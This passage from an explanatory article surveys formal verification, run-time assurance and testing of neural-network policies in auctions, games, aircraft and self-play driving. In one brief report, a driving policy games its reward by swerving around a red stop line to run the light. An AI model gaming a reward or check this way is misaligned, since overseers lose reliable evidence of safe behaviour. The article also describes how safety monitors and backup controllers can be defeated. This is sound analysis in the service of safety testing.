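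If one of the programs finds such a case, the researchers train the network further on it. They can also repair the auction after the bids arrive. Another set of programs finds the highest bid at which the provisional winner would lose, and the auction makes that the minimum price. A provisional winner who bid less doesn't get the item.

The integer programs are practical only for tiny networks. On average, the auctions earned within 0.26 percent of an upper limit on revenue with two bidders, and within 0.87 percent with five. No strategyproof auction can be expected to reach that limit. The networks' small size seems to help, because the ideal allocation contains small irregularities that break the rule, and a tiny network smooths them out.

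### What stands in the way in poker and Go

All these methods use some form of continuity. In the two-bidder example, a tester who knows the expected payoff from a bid of 0.42 also knows a lot about the payoff from 0.421. But in Go, changing the colour of one stone greatly changed KataGo's evaluation of the board, and a single stone can also decide whether a group lives. So a tester can't use a sample of Go positions to bound what happens in the rest.

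Bet sizes in no-limit hold'em look more like bids, but a policy may respond very differently to similar bets. One program that Lisý and Bowling tested had trained with four actions, and it lost far more to an opponent who could use other bet sizes than to one limited to those four. Testing a finite set of deviations missed almost all the loss, and no regularity condition was available to bound how much it could miss.

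The number of decisions is another obstacle. A game of Go can last hundreds of moves, but going from just two stages to four made the multi-stage verifier about 150 times slower. If every two further stages slowed the verifier by the same factor, a ten-stage game would take roughly 1,900 years on the same hardware.

Integer programming needs no grid, but it has to represent every unit of the network. The two-bidder auction network had 256 hidden units and made one decision. The 20 blocks of AlphaZero's chess network output about 330,000 activations for a single position. A bound on AlphaZero's exploitability would also have to cover all the positions an opponent could reach and the search that chooses each move.

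## Small neural agents whose behaviour can be proved

Curry and colleagues certified auction networks that make one decision, whereas an agent in a game makes many, and each decision changes the agent's next input. Researchers have proved properties of such agents over whole sequences of decisions, but only for networks with a few dozen units per layer, and often for no more than about ten steps.

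### Bounding one decision

Suppose an agent measures how its speed differs from that of the car ahead, scaled to a number d between −1 and 1, and brakes if its network outputs a positive score. The score is

ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.2) + 0.5

where ReLU(x) equals x if x is positive and zero otherwise. A tester wants to prove that the score is at least 0.5 for every d. Trying a million values would leave the gaps between them unchecked.

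Interval arithmetic covers every value at once by passing ranges through the network. ReLU(d) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(d − 0.2) lies between 0 and 0.8, so the score lies between 0 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3 and 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove anything useful. The lower bound is unreachable because it combines ReLU(d) = 0, which requires d to be zero or less, with ReLU(d − 0.2) = 0.8, which requires d = 1.

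The verifier can avoid such impossible combinations by splitting the range at d = 0 and d = 0.2, where the two ReLUs switch on. Within each piece the network is a simple formula:

| Range of d | ReLU(d) | ReLU(d − 0.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.2 | d | 0 | d + 0.5 |
| 0.2 to 1 | d | d − 0.2 | 0.7 |

The score is therefore never below 0.5. The verifier has to simplify the formula before bounding it, because interval arithmetic on the last piece treats the two copies of d as unrelated and would still give a minimum of −0.1.

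Each ReLU that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 20 of them can produce about a million. The general problem is NP-hard (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 2026). Verifiers therefore settle as much as they can before splitting the problem into cases.

One way is to bound each ReLU by straight lines, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a leading verifier. If x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

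αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, ReLU(d) is at least αd and ReLU(d − 0.2) is at most 0.4(d + 1), so the score is at least (α − 0.4)d + 0.1. Choosing α = 0.4 proves that the score is at least 0.1, which is enough to show that the agent always brakes. With α = 0, the minimum is −0.3 again, so the verifier has to search for a good α. Proving the full 0.5 now takes only one split, at d = 0. To the right of it, the upper line for ReLU(d − 0.2) is 0.8d, which makes the score at least 0.2d + 0.5.

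Alpha-beta-CROWN usually searches for a counterexample first, then tries the straight-line bounds. If neither settles the question, it splits the region and processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a GPU. If time runs out, it returns no verdict. The integer programs that Curry and colleagues used are an exact alternative, but they are usually slower on large networks.

Marzari and colleagues compare methods for mapping all the unsafe inputs of an aircraft collision avoidance network, which can help a tester find everywhere a fault occurs. An exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic one took 0.3 seconds and found 90.5 percent of the unsafe region. The probabilistic method is useful for debugging, but it can't prove safety because it misses some unsafe inputs.

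### From one decision to a whole game

A policy can pass every one-step check and still reach an unsafe state after several steps. To rule this out, a verifier has to follow the repeated cycle in which each agent observes part of the environment's state, updates its memory and acts, and the environment then moves to a new state. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) allow several possible next states, for example because of wind. A proof must cover every starting state and every path that could follow from it.

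The direct approach is to unroll the loop. The verifier makes one copy of the networks and the environment for each step, then treats the chain of copies as a single large network. Loose bounds from one step become the inputs to the next, so the errors accumulate. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has a memory z, which starts at zero and changes by the rule

new z = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + old z)

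where the inputs x₁ and x₂ can take any values between 0 and 1 at each step. Interval arithmetic allows z to grow by 1 each time. It can prove that z is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three.

In fact z never leaves zero, because x₂ − x₁ can't exceed x₁ + x₂. If z is zero before a step, it is zero after it. The set containing only z = 0 is called an inductive invariant because it includes every starting state and no step leads out of it. Checking a single step from z = 0 is therefore enough to prove that z stays zero at every future step.

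In larger systems the invariant is hard to find. Hosseini and colleagues try two ways of searching for it. One begins with the starting states and adds the states they can reach until a step adds nothing new. The other begins with every possible state and applies the step repeatedly until all remaining states are safe. Either search may run out of time.

### Always and eventually

Temporal logic makes such requirements precise. "Always φ" means the condition φ holds at every step, as in "the pole always stays upright". "Eventually φ" means it holds at some step. The operators can be nested. For example, "eventually always" requires an agent to reach a target and remain there, while "always eventually" requires it to keep coming back.

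A single path to a bad state disproves an "always" property, but proving one for unlimited time takes an invariant. Unrolling k steps proves an "eventually" property if every path reaches the goal within k steps. To disprove it, the verifier can look for a lasso, a path that returns to one of its earlier states without having reached the goal and could therefore repeat the loop forever.

These questions always have a computable answer when the number of steps is fixed, but not always when it is unlimited, because a recurrent network's memory lets it, in theory, simulate any computer. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) had earlier reached a similar conclusion for networks without memory. Hosseini and colleagues object that its proof uses ReLUs to build a discontinuous function, although ReLUs can only produce continuous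 ones.

### Four verified environments

Hosseini and colleagues trained recurrent policies for four standard test environments and gave each check up to 10,000 seconds.

| Environment | Recurrent units | Property | Steps explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 16, 32 or 2 layers of 16 | The pole always stays within a set angle | Up to 9 |
| Pendulum | 10, 20 or 2 layers of 10 | The pendulum eventually swings upright | Up to 20 |
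| Lunar Lander | 2 layers of 32 | The tilt is within a set angle at step t | 1 to 10 |
| Simple Spread, 2 or 4 agents | 2 layers of 8 each | The first agent reaches a landmark and stays, or keeps returning to one | Up to 9 |

The Cart Pole results hold for unlimited time because the verifier found invariants within nine steps. The policy with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced forever, and each proof took 5 to 12 seconds. The policy with a single layer of 16 failed at every angle limit, which the verifier showed in two or three seconds. With 32 units, the verifier proved the strictest limit, 4.5 degrees, in 41 seconds but ran out of time on the limits of 6 and 18 degrees. Both follow from the 4.5-degree result, so a timeout may have more to do with the search than with the policy.

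The pendulum was harder to verify. For the two larger policies, every check took over half an hour, and three reached the time limit. The reported failures also depend on how the lasso search was implemented. The published pseudocode reports a failure whenever the states reachable at one time overlap with those reachable at an earlier time. Suppose a system can start in A or B, moves from A to B, and moves from B to the goal. B is reachable at both time 0 and time 1, so the pseudocode would report a failure even though every path reaches the goal. The program itself may correctly require a single path to return to its own earlier state.

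Hosseini and colleagues compared their method's running times on Lunar Lander with those of two earlier methods. The table gives the seconds needed to check a tilt limit of 9 degrees.

| Step checked | Unrolled network (2019) | Integer program (2023) | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 437.1 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 7,972.0 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
| 8 | Over 10,000 | 393.9 | 287.4 |
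| 10 | Over 10,000 | 2,241.2 | 553.3 |

The new method uses quickly computed bounds to determine the state of some ReLUs before it runs the integer program. Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain over the 2023 method as about an order of magnitude at later steps. But across all three tilt limits they tested, the gain is a factor of 1.3 to 4 from the fourth step on. It is far larger only in the first few steps, where the bounds often suffice without the integer program.

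Going from five steps to ten made the new method 11 times slower. At that rate, 30 steps would take about 100 days, and a landing usually takes a few hundred steps.

In Simple Spread, a cooperative task, the agents try to cover all the landmarks without colliding. Running time again grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. According to the published results, the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there but fails to keep returning to one. These results can't both be right for the formulas as printed, because an agent that stays at a landmark also satisfies the formula for returning to one. The two labels were probably swapped.

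### What an agent can ensure

"Always" and "eventually" describe what happens when every agent's policy is fixed. Strategic logic adds statements of the form "this agent can ensure φ, whatever the others do". Such a statement is true if the agent, or group of agents, has a single strategy that achieves φ against every choice by the others.

*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) presents a verifier for such statements and applies it to two aircraft on conflicting courses. Each aircraft has a collision-avoidance system made of nine networks, one for each piece of advice it could have given last. Each network has seven hidden layers of 45 units. Every second the system gives new advice, and the pilot picks one of two accelerations.

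The aircraft start within about 90 feet of each other in altitude, 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. One property is that the first pilot can ensure a vertical gap of more than 100 feet after k seconds, whatever the second pilot does. The other, weaker property is that the second pilot can't prevent such a gap. The verifier translates each property into integer programs.

Two pilots with two choices each produce four possible next states every second, so there are 1,024 paths after five seconds and about a million after ten. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, which most theorists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP.

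A proof that a pilot can ensure safety doesn't show that the pilot will, because the networks in this model only supply advice and the choice of acceleration is left open. The definition of a strategy also lets the pilot choose differently in two situations that look the same from the cockpit. This is the same mistake as letting a Kuhn poker player call when the opponent holds the jack and fold when the opponent holds the king, even though the player can't see the card. When information is hidden from the agents, a proof that they "can ensure" an outcome may therefore depend on a strategy that no real player could follow.

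Checking a trained policy against every opponent is simpler. The tester fixes the policy and treats the other agents as part of the environment, letting them take any legal action at each step. The tester then only has to check that a condition always holds or eventually holds. If the policy is deterministic, hidden information makes no difference to a requirement such as "never collide", because an opponent who can't see the policy's situation might still take the actions that cause a collision by chance. Hidden information does affect average winnings, which depend on how often an opponent can find the right action.

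In a game with a forced win, proving that an agent eventually wins whatever the opponent does would show that it cannot be exploited. Rudolph and colleagues' winning strategy for Dark Hex has this property. In poker no strategy can win every hand, so a tester needs a bound on average losses, like the bounds for auctions.

In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024) extend strategic verification to systems with any number of agents. They reduce the problem to one with a bounded number of agents and test the method on a social-dilemma game about guarding.

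Strategic logic is easier to apply to games with a finite list of states and no neural networks. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) note in *ATL\*AS* that even for these games, the time required ranges from polynomial for simple formulas to doubly exponential for the full logic. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose short lists of if-then rules, which a model checker accepts or rejects. This worked for games with up to 50 states and groups of up to 11 agents. Every accepted strategy comes with a proof, but failing to find a strategy doesn't show that none exists.

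### Computing the value of a game seen through a network

Instead of checking a given policy, one can compute what each player could guarantee. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, do this for two-player games in which agents observe a continuous environment through neural networks. Future rewards count for less than immediate ones, by a factor β below 1 for each step. The method, called value iteration, repeatedly updates an estimate V of each state's worth:

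new V(s) = minimax value of [reward(s, a) + β × average V(next state)]

The expression in brackets gives a payoff for each pair a of simultaneous actions, so each update solves a small zero-sum game.

A continuous environment has infinitely many states, so a computer can't update them one at a time. Yan and colleagues restrict the games so that V is constant on each of finitely many regions. These regions depend on where the perception network's output changes. Computing them is the same kind of task as mapping a network's unsafe inputs, which took the exact method almost two hours for one collision-avoidance network.

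The method computes a strategy with a known value and uses the neural network only for perception. It therefore avoids having to verify a strategy learned by self-play. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) extends the approach to players who can't observe the whole state.

### Where the methods stop

The most mature tools check one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues find no standard benchmark for methods that cover many steps, so the progress of these methods is hard to compare.

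Memory makes a policy particularly hard to verify. A verifier usually represents a recurrent policy's possible memory states by a simple range that contains them all. That range also includes states that no actual history could produce, so the verifier may report a failure that depends on one of them.

This gets worse with several agents. The survey's formulation for cooperative teams checks each agent separately, and Marzari and colleagues leave open when that is enough to make the team safe. Two drivers can each follow a sensible rule for passing on a narrow road and still crash if their rules differ. Marzari and colleagues expect opponents to fundamentally change both what a guarantee means and how hard it is to prove.

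Transformers, like those in the Leela networks, raise a different problem because attention isn't piecewise linear. Straight-line bounds can handle it in principle, and alpha-beta-CROWN supports the operations involved. Marzari and colleagues still consider large transformer policies an open problem, because existing methods scale poorly and don't capture well how such a policy uses a long history.

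### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to a model of the environment. Hosseini and colleagues used linear pieces to approximate the trigonometric functions that describe how the pole, the pendulum and the lander move. The approximation can be as fine as one likes, but the guarantee covers the original simulator only if the proof also allows for the remaining error. Likewise, a proof that allows for wind up to a certain strength doesn't cover stronger gusts, and one that assumes legal moves doesn't cover an opponent who breaks the rules.

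The specification may also fail to express what its author meant. The Cart Pole formula, as printed, sets an upper limit on the angle rather than on its absolute value, so it allows the pole to fall over in the negative direction. This is probably a misprint, but a verifier given that formula would certify a policy that lets the pole fall that way. A correct formula can also be too narrow. Lunar Lander's tilt can stay within the limit while the craft falls too fast, and a proof that two aircraft can be far enough apart after five seconds does not cover the other 20 seconds.

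A proof about AlphaZero's network alone doesn't cover the whole program, which searches before each move. Verifying the program would also mean unrolling the search. With 800 simulations, a single move can involve hundreds of evaluations of a network far larger than the lander's, and the result of each evaluation determines which positions the search explores next.

A filter that checks each action just before the agent takes it avoids this problem. If the filter provably blocks every action that could lead to an unsafe state, the guarantee holds however the agent chooses its actions. Marzari and colleagues call this shielding, and note that researchers have demonstrated it mainly in small games with discrete states. The filter also needs a safe alternative for every situation the agent can reach.

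Retraining changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies, even if the new policy plays almost identically in tests. The old invariant may still hold for the new network, and the tester can find out with a one-step check instead of another search. If it doesn't hold, the new policy may still be safe, but the tester has to look for a new invariant.

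## Fighter aircraft and cars, where self-play policies meet physical risk

A driving network trained by self-play can have layers of 1,024 units, while the networks in those proofs had at most a few dozen. Developers of self-driving cars and AI-flown aircraft therefore rely mainly on trials, human supervisors and simple controllers that can overrule the network. In most published trials, the opponents or drivers were not looking for the policy's weaknesses.

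### From simulated dogfights to a real aircraft

DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop AI that pilots could trust in air combat. AI agents flew simulated F-16s against each other in the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020 (DARPA, 2023). The winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the agent that came second. It switches between several policies, each trained for a different part of a dogfight. A tester can see which policy was in control when the agent lost, but not why that policy acted as it did. The agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. Five fights is a small sample, since an agent that loses 45 percent of its fights would win five in a row about 5 percent of the time.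 The human pilot was probably not the hardest opponent available, because another team's agent won the tournament.

In December 2022, AI agents flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 test flights that month. The agents came from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme and a separate Air Force programme. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* reports that four companies supplied algorithms for the DARPA flights. The X-62A later flew dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots, but the results are classified.

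Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the AI taught itself to dogfight instead of learning from records of pilots' engagements. It could have done so through self-play or by practicing against scripted opponents, and the companies may have used different methods, so it is unclear whether any agent flown on the X-62A was trained through self-play.

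The X-62A always carries a safety pilot, who can switch off the AI. Edwards Air Force Base says that nobody had to do so during the dogfights, which is evidence that the AI flew safely. It is little evidence about the AI's tactics, because losing a mock dogfight is no reason to switch the AI off. The programme's engineers also wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot, and Breaking Defense (2024) reports that they sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day.

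In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the X-62A while its agents responded to a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. In one of the latest experiments, the aircraft used live infrared data and made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop. The Air Force is using this work to develop uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside its fighters, and expects to field more than a thousand of them over the next decade.

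A one-on-one dogfight is close to a zero-sum game, so testers could train opponents in simulation to exploit these agents' weaknesses, as researchers did with Go-playing agents. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the agents flown on the X-62A.

### A simple controller that can take over

Safety algorithms for learned policies often use run-time assurance, which pairs the policy with a backup controller simple enough to check thoroughly. Before each action, a monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits afterwards. If not, the backup takes over. It is unclear how closely the X-62A's safety algorithms follow this design.

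Suppose an aircraft must stay above 1,500 metres. The backup needs t seconds to take control, then pulls up with a net upward acceleration a. An aircraft descending at speed v will lose a further

vt + v²/(2a)

before it levels out. If t is 0.5 seconds and a is 30 m/s², the loss is 450 metres at a descent speed of 150 m/s and 767 metres at 200 m/s. The backup therefore has to take over by 1,950 metres in the first case and by about 2,270 metres in the second.

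If the monitor always acts in time, the aircraft never leaves the set of states from which the backup can recover. That set is an inductive invariant, like those that Hosseini and colleagues' verifier searched for. As with shielding, the proof has to cover only the monitor, the backup and a model of the aircraft, not the learned policy.

The proof depends on the model being right. If damage reduces a to 20 m/s², an aircraft descending at 150 m/s needs about 640 metres to level out, so it would sink almost 190 metres below the limit.

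Keeping a safe distance from another aircraft is harder than staying above a fixed altitude, because the other aircraft also moves. The monitor's guarantee depends on an assumed limit on how sharply that aircraft can turn. If the limit is too low, a sharper turn breaks the guarantee. If the limit covers every possible turn, the backup may take over so early that the policy can never get close enough to fight.

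Run-time assurance also doesn't prevent bad strategy within the limits. A policy can stay within every altitude and speed limit while flying straight into an opponent's line of fire. The backup may create a weakness because its response is predictable. An opponent who knows that the backup always pulls up near 1,500 metres could lure the aircraft into a dive and attack as it levels out. KataGo's patch against early passing created a new weakness in much the same way.

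### What a clean record shows

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. This is the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

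If all 27 of the X-62A's intercepts succeeded, for example, the rule would put the failure rate below about 11 percent. But intercepts on the same flight share the weather, the aircraft and probably the software, so they are not fully independent. If we count each flight as one trial, n is 8 and the exact formula gives a limit of 31 percent.

The count also restarts whenever a software change could introduce new failures. A team that revises its software within a day can fix problems quickly but may never collect many trials of any one version.

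The opponents matter even more, because the limit applies only to opponents chosen the same way as those in the test. The May 2023 version of KataGo, playing with search, won all 400 games against the original adversary, so by the rule of three its loss rate against that adversary was below 0.75 percent. The retrained adversary won 47 percent of its games, a result that more trials against the original adversary could not have ruled out.

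### 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving

In driving, simulation can supply almost any number of trials. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. It costs under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 in total.

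Each simulated world contains up to 150 road users, all controlled by one network. The network trains with PPO and uses no human driving data. The simulator gives each road user its own size and its own reward weights, such as the penalty for a collision or for running a red light. The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of the others. It therefore has to drive among cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the traffic, with no advance information about which is which.

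Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also impaired some drivers to make the policy more defensive. Up to 5 percent occasionally couldn't see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent braked sharply at random.

The policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax) without further training. The table compares its collisions on two of these benchmarks with its results on long drives in Gigaflow.

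| Test | Other vehicles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Rule-based cars that follow lane centres | 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios |
| Waymax | Rule-based cars on recorded human routes | 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios |
| Long drives in Gigaflow | Copies of the policy, all set to prioritise safety | One incident per 3 million km, or 17.5 years |

The developers reviewed every collision on the two benchmarks. In nuPlan, they attributed nine to invalid starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, two to other vehicles that ran red lights, and none to the policy. In Waymax, they judged the policy at fault in five avoidable collisions, though other factors also contributed.

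Each of the 44,097 benchmark scenarios covers less than 100 metres, so together they amount to under 4,410 kilometres. The five avoidable collisions therefore work out to at least one every 900 kilometres or so. In the long drives, the policy had one incident of any kind every 3 million kilometres. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark scenarios probably contain more difficult moments per kilometre than ordinary driving, and some contain sensor errors. Even so, a gap of more than three-thousandfold suggests that the long-drive figure depends heavily on the test conditions.

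For those long drives, the developers reduced the random disturbances, let the policy act more often and set every driver to prioritise safety. The result therefore mainly shows how well careful copies of one policy avoid each other. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite, for reference, a US average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but US drivers share the road with distracted, drunk and aggressive people.

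By the rule of three, for 95 percent confidence that a policy crashes less often than this, it would have to drive about 2.5 million kilometres without a crash. Gigaflow can simulate that distance in about 21 minutes, so distance is no longer a practical obstacle to testing in simulation. The difficulty is making the simulated road users, vehicles and sensors similar enough to the real ones. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception.

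### Conventions that only copies share

*TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow for training only on synthetic maps. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) used a similar approach on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, to prepare for driving on real roads. Its two policies had driving scores of 29 and 30 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. Their networks had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and trained on 57 and 630 years of driving, so the scores are weak evidence about self-play at Gigaflow's scale, and the policies' specific failures are more informative.

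Some of the red-light violations came from a loophole in the reward for obeying traffic lights. The simulator penalises a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line spans only the lane that enters the junction. The policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and continued through the red light. Sisask and colleagues attribute 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to this manoeuvre. A formal proof that the policy never crosses a red stop line would not rule it out, because the car goes around the line.

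The policy also learned its own rules about which car gives way. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 situations in which one copy of the policy approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another on a side road marked with a stop line. The copies never collided, but in 59 percent of cases the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one situation.

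The rule of three puts the collision rate in such situations below about 5 percent, but that bound applies only when both cars run this policy. A human driver on the main road expects a car on the side road to wait. If the policy controls the car on the side road and drives as if the human will give way, the cars may crash.

Other researchers have raised the same concern. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) says that self-play often overfits to the model's own behaviour, although Gigaflow's varied rewards counter this. According to *SPACeR* (2025), policies trained this way may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) add a small amount of human driving data to self-play. This could teach a policy human conventions, but the data presumably include few drivers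 trying to cause a crash.

### A road user who wants a crash

Gigaflow's inattentive drivers and random braking make its traffic more dangerous, but they don't target the policy's weaknesses. Random braking only occasionally comes at the worst moment, but a trained attacker could learn to brake then every time. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't appear to have tested the policy against a road user trained to make it crash.

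Sisask and colleagues' results suggest that careful driving gives limited protection even against drivers who are merely reckless. In 49 percent of collisions late in training, one of the vehicles had a collision-penalty weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. If vehicles met at random, only 19 percent of pairs would include such a vehicle. The other vehicle's weight made little difference to the collision rate.

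A direct test would freeze the policy and train an attacker that drives one nearby car. Rewarding the attacker for any collision would mostly teach it to ram the policy's car, which no driver can always prevent. Testers could instead require the attacker to obey traffic law, just as KataGo's adversary could make only legal moves. They could also count only the crashes that a careful reference driver would avoid in the same situation. Any success would give a lower bound on how often an attacker could cause crashes under those rules.

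Even if this test covered 14 percent of Gigaflow's training distance, matching the share of compute that KataGo's adversary used, simulating those 224 million kilometres would cost the developers only about $1,100. Outsiders can't run the test as easily because Gigaflow is closed-source.

When Sisask and colleagues' policy tried to overtake in the CARLA simulator and met an oncoming car, both cars sometimes braked and neither moved again. An attacker could try to cause such a standoff deliberately to stop a truck without a crash. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the company trains autonomous trucks with self-play, so this risk may soon matter outside simulation.

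### What official guidance asks of testing

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It calls for verification of hardware and software and for realistic testing. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), testing should show that a weapon works as anticipated against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the intended time and area, or else stop or request further operator input. If machine learning changes how the system operates, it must be tested again.

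The directive therefore does address an opponent who adapts, but it sets no maximum failure rate and does not specify how thoroughly testers must search for countermeasures. A few days of mock combat against human pilots and months of training exploiters could both count as realistic tests. For KataGo, matches against professionals and matches against trained exploiters gave opposite results.

These rules may soon change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if the new version compressed testing, evaluation and verification. The deadline passed on September 3, but as of early October the 2023 directive still appears to be the latest public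 version.

EASA, the European Union's civil aviation safety agency, has published a non-binding concept paper on machine learning that covers systems which assist people or work in a team with them. Its central idea is learning assurance, under which developers should show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model generalises and stays robust within its intended conditions. Most of this guidance concerns models trained on datasets. A policy trained by self-play generates its own data, so developers would first have to decide what it means for those data to represent real traffic.

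EASA's guidance treats deliberate attacks mainly as information security problems, such as tampering with a system's data or inputs. It doesn't call for training an opponent that behaves legally but looks for situations the policy handles badly. That omission is reasonable for two airliners, whose pilots both want to avoid a collision, but it would be a serious gap for delivery drones or driverless lorries that someone has a reason to stop.
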